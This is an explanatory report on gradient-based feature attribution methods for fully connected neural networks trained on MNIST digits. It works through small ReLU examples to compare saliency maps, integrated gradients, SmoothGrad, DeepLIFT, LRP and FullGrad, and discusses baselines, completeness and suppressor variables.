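# Gradient-based feature attribution in fully connected neural networks: do importance maps show what the model uses?

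## Fully connected networks and maps of feature importance

Feature attribution scores each input to a machine-learning model by how much it mattered to a prediction. For a neural network, the score that takes the least computation is a derivative, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. If the inputs are the pixels of an image, the scores form another image, called an importance map. Fully connected networks, the simplest kind of neural network, give good reason to be cautious about treating this map as a record of which pixels the network used, as people tend to do.

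Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units (a unit is the network's basic calculating element) to read handwritten digits, and it named the right digit 98.3% of the time. When a network of this kind correctly reads a clear 7, we can map how sensitive its score for "7" is to each pixel. The map tends to show a scatter of dots, some on the pen stroke, some beside it and some in the blank margin, rather than the faint 7 one would hope to see.

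*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) describes a fully connected network, with 400 units between input and output, that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Most of the importance map's weight fell on the right digit. But some points reacted strongly and others weakly, and considerable weight fell on the image border, which carries no information. Other kinds of network have similar problems. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes the raw gradient maps of image classifiers as typically noisy, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports no coherent pattern in the gradients of ordinary networks, including digit classifiers.

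The scattered dots could come from the network or from the map. The network may really decide by scattered pixels, in which case the dots accurately show a strange way of reading digits. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists this as one hypothesis. The map could also be misleading, since a derivative at a single point may pick up meaningless local fluctuations or miss a feature whose effect has already levelled off. Bau (2024), in the course notes *Salience Maps*, distrusts very speckled maps for a simpler reason, arguing that the dark pixels between two bright ones are probably part of the same shape, so it is implausible that they have no importance.

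The viewer may also be misreading the map, taking it as an explanation of why the network classified the image as a 7. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the mistake with an image of a car. A sensitivity map shows what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

These explanations call for different repairs. If the network is at fault, making the map cleaner only hides the problem. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes roughly this objection to methods that produce cleaner maps, since they may obscure how sensitive a model is to the background. If the expectation is at fault, only the caption needs to change.

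### From pixels to scores

The digits in these experiments come from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is greyscale, measures 28 by 28 pixels and has a label from 0 to 9. MNIST is now an easy data set, but it suits this subject because anyone can see whether the map of a 7 looks like a 7.

A fully connected network (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) takes an image as a list of numbers. A program reads the pixels row by row, which gives 28 × 28 = 784 entries. Entry 1 is the top left pixel, entry 28 is the top right, and entry 29 is directly beneath entry 1, but nothing in the list marks entries 1 and 29 as neighbours. If one shuffled the 784 positions in the same way for every image, a fully connected network could learn the digits just as well, though a person could no longer read them. To draw a map, the program arranges the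 784 scores back into a square so that the viewer can see which pixels are neighbours.

The numbers used to represent grey values depend on a convention. Kindermans and colleagues first coded them from 0 to 1 and then, for comparison, from −1 to 0, while the 2015 experiment with the distractor digits used a range from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Some attribution methods multiply by the pixel's value, so their results depend on whether black is coded as zero.

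The list goes into the first layer, where each unit has one weight for each entry and one further number, the bias. The unit multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, a unit with weights *w* and bias *b* turns the list *x* into max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*). Without a nonlinear activation function, stacked layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

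Every unit of the second layer receives every output of the first, and each later layer is connected to the one before it in the same way, which is why the network is called "fully connected". Such a network has a large number of weights. In the network used by Kindermans and colleagues, the first layer alone has 784 × 1,024, or 802,816.

The last layer has ten units, one for each digit, and no ReLU. Their outputs are raw scores called logits, and the network predicts the digit with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Gradient maps often use the gradient of the logit instead of the probability, because the probability of "7" can also rise when the scores of the other digits fall.

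The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on a batch of training images are from the labels. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, working backwards through the layers. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Kindermans and colleagues repeated this process for ten passes through the training set.

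Backpropagation can also compute the input gradient. The calculation holds the weights fixed, treats the pixels as the variables, starts from a logit instead of the loss, and carries the derivatives one step further, to the input. A single backward pass yields all 784 derivatives, so the method takes very little compute, which partly explains its popularity. But training optimizes the network's outputs, not its input derivatives, and *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, points out that training does not push a network to keep its gradients smooth.

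### Convolutional networks and tree ensembles

Most work on importance maps for images concerns convolutional networks, which keep the image as a grid. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a stroke can be recognised in the same way wherever it appears. Many convolutional networks also shrink the grid between layers by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and they end in one or more fully connected layers. They use far fewer weights than fully connected networks. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) trained both kinds on MNIST. Their convolutional network has about 111,000 parameters, while their fully connected network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) has 1.24 million. Papers do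 not always distinguish the two kinds of network. For example, Kindermans and colleagues introduce an experiment as being on a convolutional network, but in the next sentence they describe a multilayer perceptron, which is a fully connected network.

Tree ensembles are another kind of model, commonly used for tabular data. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature (is the patient's age above 60?), and the results determine the prediction. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees. In both cases, the output stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a gradient map would be blank. Users of tree ensembles have other importance measures,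 the most familiar of which give each feature one score for the whole model.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as which pixels mattered when the network classified a particular image as a 7. A global explanation describes the model across all its inputs, such as which columns of a table it generally depends on. An importance map is local because it holds one number per feature for one input, and a different image of a 7 gets a different map. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Explainability* that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms for these numbers. This usage is unfortunate because a pixel can score high on sensitivity and low on contribution.

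Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues established gradients as explanations of single decisions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010). Researchers had long used sensitivity analysis, and a few had applied something like it to multilayer perceptrons, for instance by varying one input across an interval while holding the others fixed. But most methods at the time showed only which features were useful over a whole data set, and Baehrens and colleagues wrote that decision trees were the only classifiers that explained an individual answer. They proposed taking the gradient of the predicted class probability at the data point being explained. A large entry in the gradient marks an influential feature, and its sign shows which way the prediction would move if the feature increased.

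One of their examples shows how a global score can understate a feature's importance. The task was to distinguish the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by petal and sepal measurements. The local explanations for the other two species pointed in opposite directions, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Averaging these signed scores over all the flowers would partly cancel them, even though the classifier relies mostly on petal size.

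Baehrens and colleagues also produced quite readable maps for handwritten digits, using a support vector machine (a classifier that compares a new input with stored training examples) with 100 training digits. For a 2 that the classifier had to tell from an 8, the map marked the missing strokes that would turn one into the other. In a sense, this shows that gradient maps of digits need not be noisy. But the gradient came from a smooth function that approximated the classifier's output, and it was a weighted sum of differences between the input digit and the training digits. It was therefore more or less bound to look like pen strokes, which is not guaranteed for the gradient of a fully connected network.

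Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended gradient-based attribution to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. They took the absolute values of these derivatives and arranged them as an image, which they called a saliency map. They added that one could expect the pixels it marked to correspond to the object's location.

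Simonyan and colleagues had some evidence for the expectation that the map for an image of a 7 will look like a faint 7. They used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, without training on any location labels, and reached a respectable error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train for the task. But they took only the most salient 5% of pixels as a starting point for the object and let a colour-segmentation algorithm fill in the rest, because the map might catch only the object's most distinctive part. The result supports the claim that the brightest pixels tend to fall on the object. It does not show that the map traces the object's outline, and it comes from a convolutional network rather than a fully connected one.

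### What people use the maps for

One use of importance maps is to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. High accuracy can come from an artefact in the data, and Montavon and colleagues recommend explanation methods as part of checking for this. They describe a test that measures how far a classifier depends on an object's surroundings by comparing the total score inside the box around the object with the total outside it. Such checks are pressing in medicine and driving. An inaccurate map would lead people to reject a sound model if it wrongly marked the background, or to accept a bad one if it wrongly marked the object.

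Engineers also use visualisations of a network's workings to improve it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used them to diagnose a leading image classifier and found architectures that outperformed it. This use requires fairly little proof that a visualisation is accurate, because an engineer misled by one finds out when the redesigned network does no better.

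Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top, and five known to counteract harm ranked near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The gradients for individual compounds also matched toxicologists' finding that epoxides, which are usually harmful, are not harmful in steroids. For a second substructure, the gradients suggested a similar exception that Baehrens and colleagues had not seen in the pharmaceutical literature.

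This is about as good as the case for gradients gets, and it depends on the chemists having a list of right answers to compare with, which is unusual. Even so, a gradient explains the model, whether or not the model is right about chemistry. Baehrens and colleagues say that their method works just as well on a classifier with a large error. For most maps, nobody has a list of any kind. Kindermans and colleagues observe that a true answer would require knowing in full how the network decides, which is what the map was supposed to reveal.

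Inspecting an importance map by eye also can't settle whether it shows what the model uses. Cohen and Gilmore modified a fully connected network so that each unit's output depended partly on a small patch of the layer below. Its gradient maps then favoured the digit over the background, as a viewer would want. Replacing pixels of the digit with random noise reduced accuracy to 85.3%, while replacing an equal number of background pixels reduced it to 79.8%.

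## What gradient methods compute in a fully connected network

If we can't judge an importance map by looking at it, we can start with how it was computed. Gradient methods all build on the input gradient, which has an exact and fairly simple form in a ReLU network.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers computes each output, such as the logit for "7", from the list of pixels *x* in three steps. The first hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and the second computes h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are their biases. The logit is f(x) = w·h₂ + c, where *w* holds the weights from the second layer to that logit and *c* is its bias.

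The derivative of ReLU is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. A unit with a positive sum is active. For a given image, let D₁ be the square matrix that has a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit in the first layer and zeros everywhere else, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. The chain rule then gives the input gradient:

∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w

The raised T means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. Read from right to left, the formula is the backward pass. It starts with *w*, which shows how fast the logit rises with the output of each second-layer unit. D₂ erases the entries of inactive units, W₂ᵀ carries the rest back to the first layer, D₁ erases the inactive units there, and W₁ᵀ carries what is left to the pixels. (Guided backpropagation alters this pass by also discarding negative values at each ReLU, so it no longer computes a gradient.)

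The derivative for one pixel is also a sum over routes. Each route runs from the pixel through one unit in each of the two hidden layers to the logit. If both units are active, the route adds the product of its three weights; otherwise it adds zero. With 1,024 units in each layer, every pixel has about a million routes, and their positive and negative contributions can cancel in the pixel's score.

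### One weight vector for each region

A small enough change to the image generally leaves every active unit active and every inactive unit inactive. As long as that holds, multiplying by D₁ and D₂ does exactly what ReLU does, and the whole network collapses to

f(x) = g·x + β, with g = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w and β = w·D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + c

*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives the same result for any number of layers. All the inputs that share one pattern of active units form a region, and within it the network is a linear (strictly, affine) model with weights *g* and a constant β. Each unit adds a linear inequality that determines which side of zero its sum must fall on. The region is therefore a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and no dents, as *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) describes it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have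 Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves the convexity for a wider class of piecewise linear networks. A trained ReLU network is thus a finite collection of linear models, each applying in its own region, and *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a closed formula for each of them.

So the input gradient is the weight vector of the linear model that applies to the image. The linear function that Simonyan and colleagues used as an approximation is therefore exact inside the region. But the gradient omits the constant β and carries no information about the neighbouring regions or how close they are. Most of the other methods are meant to make up for one or both omissions.

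### Sensitivity without contribution, and the reverse

A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to show the trouble:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The hidden unit has weights −1 and −1 and bias 1, and the output has weight −1 and bias 1. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates the two regions.

At (0.6, 0.2), the output is 0.8. The hidden unit is active, so the gradient is its weight vector (−1, −1) times the output weight −1, which gives (1, 1). At (1.5, 0.5), the output is 1. The hidden unit's sum is −1, so the unit is inactive and the gradient is (0, 0).

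At (1.5, 0.5), the output isn't sensitive to either input, since a slight change to either one leaves it at 1. This flattening of the output is called saturation. The inputs still contribute to the output, which would be 0 if both were zero. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use this same network to illustrate saturation and point out that removing features one at a time doesn't solve the problem. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so each input looks unnecessary even though the two together account for the entire output.

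Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned the complaint into a formal requirement. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient fails this requirement on the one-variable function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. They named the requirement "Sensitivity", but it concerns what this report calls contribution, and even an exact measure of local sensitivity can fail it.

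### Gradient times input

The cheapest way to get from sensitivity towards contribution is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The reasoning comes from linear models. If the output is a weighted sum, a feature's value times its weight is exactly what the feature adds to the total. At (0.6, 0.2), the method gives (0.6, 0.2), which sums to the output of 0.8. The network is equally sensitive to both inputs here, but x₁ contributes three times as much because its value is three times as large.

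At (1.5, 0.5), gradient times input gives (0, 0) because the gradient there is zero. In the formula f(x) = g·x + β, the scores add up to g·x, so they differ from the output by β, which is 0 in the first region of the example and 1 in the second. If a network has no biases, β is zero everywhere and the scores always add up to the output. Ordinary networks have biases, so gradient times input does not in general satisfy completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

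Biases also make the scores jump. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU unit with a bias of −10, whose output is zero until the input passes 10. When the input rises from slightly below 10 to slightly above it, the output barely changes, but the gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to slightly above 10. Above the threshold, the method also assigns −10 to the bias.

### Integrated gradients

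Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to collect gradients along the way from a baseline x′ to the input, instead of taking a single gradient at the end. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the input.

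In a ReLU network, the line passes through a series of regions, and the gradient is constant in each. Integrated gradients therefore averages these gradients, weighting each by the share of the line inside its region. On the way from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), the sum of the inputs reaches 1 halfway. The gradient is (1, 1) for the first half and (0, 0) for the second, so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying this by the changes in the two inputs, 1.5 and 0.5, gives (0.75, 0.25), which adds up to the output of 1. For (0.6, 0.2), the whole line lies in the first region, so the result is (0.6, 0.2), the same as for gradient times input.

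The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). By the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line from x′ to x is the sum, over all features, of the feature's total change times the output's derivative with respect to that feature. Integrating this sum along the line gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating each term gives that feature's score.

Programs approximate the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise checking the total and adding points if it is too far off. In the small example, however, 20 evenly spaced points ending at the input give a total of 0.9 instead of 1, because the gradient drops abruptly to zero and only nine of the points fall before the drop.

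Completeness alone does not determine the scores. If x₁ changes before x₂ on the way from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5), the output reaches 1 before x₂ moves, and the scores are (1, 0). If x₂ changes first, they are (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to 1, as do the straight line's scores, (0.75, 0.25). Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Averaging over all the orders in which features could change also treats them alike, and it gives Shapley values, which TreeSHAP computes for tree ensembles. The two approaches can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

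### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but it takes them from a cloud of points around the input. It adds random noise to the image *n* times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages:

SG(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + noise)

The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *SmoothGrad* recommends setting σ to 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and found little visible change beyond 50 copies. The method averages the weight vectors of all the linear models in the neighbourhood, weighting each by how often the noisy copies land in its region.

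In the example, with σ set to a rather large 0.5 and many noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives about (0.61, 0.61) at (0.6, 0.2), because 61% of the copies stay in the sloping region. At (1.5, 0.5) it gives about (0.08, 0.08). These nonzero scores show that the output could change some distance away, which the plain gradient misses. At each point, however, both inputs get the same score, even though one value is three times the other. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity over a neighbourhood. It has no baseline, and its scores do not satisfy completeness, although one can apply the same averaging to integrated gradients or any other gradient method.

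The added noise can push pixels outside the valid range. For instance, if black is coded as 0, a given black pixel falls below 0 in half of the noisy copies, and no training image contains such values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples, as much as 12.62% in one experiment.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

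DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' own remedy for saturation, runs the network on both the input and a reference input (their term for a baseline) and compares each unit's two activations. At each ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its incoming sum. In the example, moving from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) lowers the hidden unit's sum by 2, from 1 to −1, and its output by 1, from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore ½, where the derivative was 0, and the scores are (0.75, 0.25), the same as for integrated gradients. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, and its rules guarantee completeness.

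Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit's share is divided among the units below it in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight. A small constant ε keeps the division stable. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from such adjustments, the original rules give the same result as gradient times input up to a scaling factor, so LRP has the same saturation problem. At (1.5, 0.5), the hidden unit's activation is zero, so it receives no share and passes none to the inputs. Without biases, and with negligible ε, the shares add up to the output. With biases, whether they do depends on whether the rule also assigns shares to the biases.

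| Method | Scores at (0.6, 0.2), where the output is 0.8 | Scores at (1.5, 0.5), where the output is 1 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | (0.61, 0.61) | (0.08, 0.08) | No |
| Gradient times input | (0.6, 0.2) | (0, 0) | Guaranteed only without biases |
| LRP | (0.6, 0.2) | (0, 0) | Guaranteed only without biases |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.75, 0.25) | Yes |
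| Integrated gradients | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.75, 0.25) | Yes |

Four of the six methods give the same attributions at the first point, where the network behaves as a linear model from the baseline to that point. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more general conditions under which these four coincide or approximate one another.

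DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can still part company, because DeepLIFT looks inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues write one function in two ways:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this difference a defect because training might produce either network by accident, and they show that LRP has the same defect. Methods that always give the same attributions for equivalent networks are called implementation invariant, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among them. The objection is convincing if an explanation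 should describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less so if it should describe how a particular network does its calculation, since these two networks calculate differently.

Attribution methods often disagree outside toy examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

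### The baseline settles the answer

A contribution is always relative to something, so the integrated gradients scores for the output at (1.5, 0.5) depend on the starting point, which can be any input. From (0, 0), where the output is 0, the scores are (0.75, 0.25). From (0, 0.5), where the output is already 0.5, they are (0.5, 0). From (1, 1), they are (0, 0) because the output is 1 at both ends. All three sets of scores are correct and complete, but each explains the difference from a different starting output.

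For images, the usual baseline is a black image, with black coded as zero. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel receives no contribution, even if the network uses it. *SmoothGrad* gives the example of a black ball on a white background, where a map that multiplies by the pixel values can never highlight the ball.

A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 largely in the blank space on the left, where the 8 has two more strokes. A network may well use this blank space as evidence for a 3. The plain gradient can mark the gap, as it did in Baehrens and colleagues' map of a 2. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero to every black pixel, so the gap and the margin stay empty. All the colour in the map then falls on the pen strokes, and the result looks something like the faint digit the viewer hoped to see. The formula confines the colour to the strokes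 even when the network's weights are random.

With a white baseline, fully white strokes get zero attribution instead. The same reversal can happen without anyone choosing a baseline, since Shrikumar and colleagues observe that gradient times input implicitly uses an all-zero reference. In the −1 to 0 coding that Kindermans and colleagues tried, zero means white, so gradient times input gives zero attribution to the whitest part of each stroke. In a table of medical data, zero may represent an impossible blood pressure, or an average one if the analyst first subtracted each column's mean.

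Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that gives an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. They expect a black image to give cleaner pictures of edges than random noise, though both would meet these criteria. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used black for handwritten digits because the background is black. For DNA sequences, which have no equivalent of black, they either used the average frequencies of the four letters as the baseline or averaged the scores over many shuffled copies of the sequence.

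Later work has mostly tried to make the choice of baseline matter less. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting of the method and examines the assumptions implicit in each option. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) mentions averaging over a black and a white baseline, and proposes a technique that does not require setting one. Expected Gradients, a method from 2021, draws many baselines from the training data, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. None of this removes the dependence on the baseline, and averaging over baselines is itself a choice about what to compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report the baseline along with the map. This seems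 a minimum requirement for a digit map, since the baseline determines which pixels can be marked as important.

### Why one score per feature cannot do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that no single map can describe both the local behaviour and the full output of a network with biases.

They ask for two properties. The first, weak dependence, is that the map stays the same throughout a region and depends only on the weights and constant of the linear model that applies there. The input gradient has this property. The second is a loose form of completeness. Some formula must recover the output from the map and the input, but the scores need not add up to a particular value. If there is a baseline, the formula must recover the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, and it may also use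 the baseline and its map.

The argument is a matter of counting. With D features, the linear model in a region has D weights and one constant, which makes D + 1 numbers. The map has only D. So there must be different linear models that produce the same map, and from the map alone no formula can tell which of them produced the output. (Strictly speaking, this assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights, since a sufficiently perverse code can pack two numbers into one. No practical method does so.)

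The small network shows the problem for the input gradient when compared with a second network, 2 − ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂), which has the same weights but different biases. At the baseline (0, 0), both networks have output 0 and gradient (1, 1). At (3, 1), both have gradient (0, 0), but the first network's output is 1 and the second's is 2. The networks differ only in where their outputs flatten, which depends on the biases and cannot be determined from the gradients at these two points.

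Integrated gradients has the opposite flaw, because it recovers the output difference but its scores vary within a region. The scores are (0.25, 0.75) at (0.5, 1.5) and (0.75, 0.25) at (1.5, 0.5), even though both points lie in the same region, where the network's output is constant.

Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which integrated gradients ranks the features differently at two points in the same linear region. Their function has jumps, which a ReLU network can't produce, but the ranking also changes for the continuous function x₁ + 3x₂ + 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1). Wherever x₁ is above 1, the gradient is (5, 3), so the output is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (3.5, 4.5) at (1.5, 1.5), which ranks x₂ first, but (16, 12) at (4, 4), which ranks x₁ first.

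Srinivas and Fleuret call such results counter-intuitive, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* makes the same criticism of path-based methods in general. The criticism applies if the scores are read as sensitivities. The scores make sense as contributions, however, because two thirds of the path from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ has the larger weight. The result shows that one map cannot be read as both sensitivities and contributions.

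There are two exceptions, which Srinivas and Fleuret regard as corner cases. If the network has no biases, the constants are zero and D numbers are enough. If the input and the baseline lie in the same region, the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, which is why there was no conflict at (0.6, 0.2).

Their way out is to stop insisting on one score per feature and to give the biases scores of their own. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that the output equals the sum of the inputs times their derivatives. A bias behaves like the weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the same rule covers networks with biases:

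f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

Here *b* lists every bias in the network, and ∇_b f contains the output's derivatives with respect to those biases. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradients and the bias terms together the full gradient. It satisfies weak dependence and recovers the output exactly. At (0.6, 0.2), the inputs contribute 0.6 and 0.2, the output bias contributes 1, and the hidden unit's bias contributes −1, for a total of 0.8. At (1.5, 0.5), the output bias contributes 1 and all other terms are zero.

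The second set of numbers is correct, but it doesn't give most people what they want from an explanation. It attributes the output to a constant inside the network and doesn't show which inputs pushed the hidden unit into its flat region. The full gradient can account for the output without a baseline because it attributes only part of the output to features and the rest to constants like this one.

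To produce a single image again, Srinivas and Fleuret add the bias terms to the map of gradient times input, after taking absolute values and rescaling. They call the result FullGrad. In their tests on convolutional image classifiers, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by the other methods, including Grad-CAM (a method for convolutional networks). But FullGrad still gives one score per pixel, so the incompatibility applies to it too, and Srinivas and Fleuret describe it as an approximation. Its performance also depends on how the scores are processed. Taking absolute values helped in that kind of test but hurt in one where the task was to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

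Even this picture can't be drawn for a fully connected network. The bias terms of a convolutional layer have positions on the image grid, so a program can lay them over the image. A hidden unit in a fully connected network depends on all 784 pixels, so its bias has no position on the image. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the full gradient of one logit consists of 784 numbers for the pixels and 2,049 for the biases, and only the 784 pixel numbers can be arranged into a square.

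## Three meanings of "the model uses this feature"

Sensitivity and contribution can differ, as in the saturated network above, but both are properties of the function the network computes, and anyone with the weights can calculate them without seeing any data. People who say that a model uses a feature often mean instead that the feature carries information about the target, as a shadow on a scan carries information about cancer. This is association, the statistical dependence between a feature and the target. It is a property of the data, and one can measure it without training a network.

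A problem with two features is enough to separate the three meanings. Let the target be a quantity *s*, let *d* be a disturbance that is independent of *s*, and let both average zero. The features are

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

If x₁ = *s* + *d* and x₂ = *d*, where *s* is the target and *d* is independent of it, then x₁ − x₂ recovers the target exactly, so the best linear model has weights (1, −1). When *s* is 2 and *d* is 1, x₁ is 3, x₂ is 1 and the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), so the output is equally sensitive to both features. With a zero baseline, x₁ contributes 3 to the output and x₂ contributes −1. But only x₁ is associated with the target, and someone who knew only x₂ could do no better than guess the average of *s*.

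Conversely, if the data contained another noisy reading of *s*, that feature would be associated with the target, but the exact solution would give it a weight of zero.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no association with the target but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. The idea is old, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) cites a 1941 paper by Paul Horst on predictors that are independent of what they help to predict. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model adjusts for age, which makes age a suppressor. In photographs, lighting or weather can also be a suppressor.

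A suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. If an instrument records the disturbance in different units, so that x₂ = d/10, the exact solution becomes x₁ − 10x₂. The gradient then gives the suppressor ten times the importance of x₁, the only feature that carries information about the target.

### The pattern correction

In 2014, Haufe and other colleagues published a correction for linear models of brain recordings, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate. A linear model's weights show how to get from the features to the signal. The correction turns this round and asks how strongly the signal shows up in each feature. It multiplies the weights *w* by the covariance matrix Σ of the features and divides by the variance of the output:

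a = Σw / Var(w·x)

In the example, write σₛ² for the variance of *s* and σ_d² for the variance of *d*. The variance of x₁ is σₛ² + σ_d², the variance of x₂ is σ_d², and their covariance is also σ_d². Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives

- for x₁: (σₛ² + σ_d²) − σ_d² = σₛ²
- for x₂: σ_d² − σ_d² = 0

The output is *s*, with variance σₛ², so the result is (1, 0). These values are the coefficients of *s* in x₁ = 1·s + d and x₂ = 0·s + d.

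The correction works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the model's output. Here the output equals *s*, which is unrelated to x₂, so the entry for x₂ is zero. In linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two classes, the weights are the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages. Multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix returns that difference, so a feature with the same average in both classes gets zero.

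*Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* stresses that the covariance is with the predicted target, not the actual one. This keeps the correction tied to the model, but it can also mark a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a poorer model outputs only x₁. If *s* and *d* have equal variance, the correction gives (1, 0.5). The feature x₂ gets 0.5 despite having zero weight and no association with the target, because the model has left the disturbance in its output. The correction reliably gives a suppressor zero only if the model has cancelled the disturbance completely.

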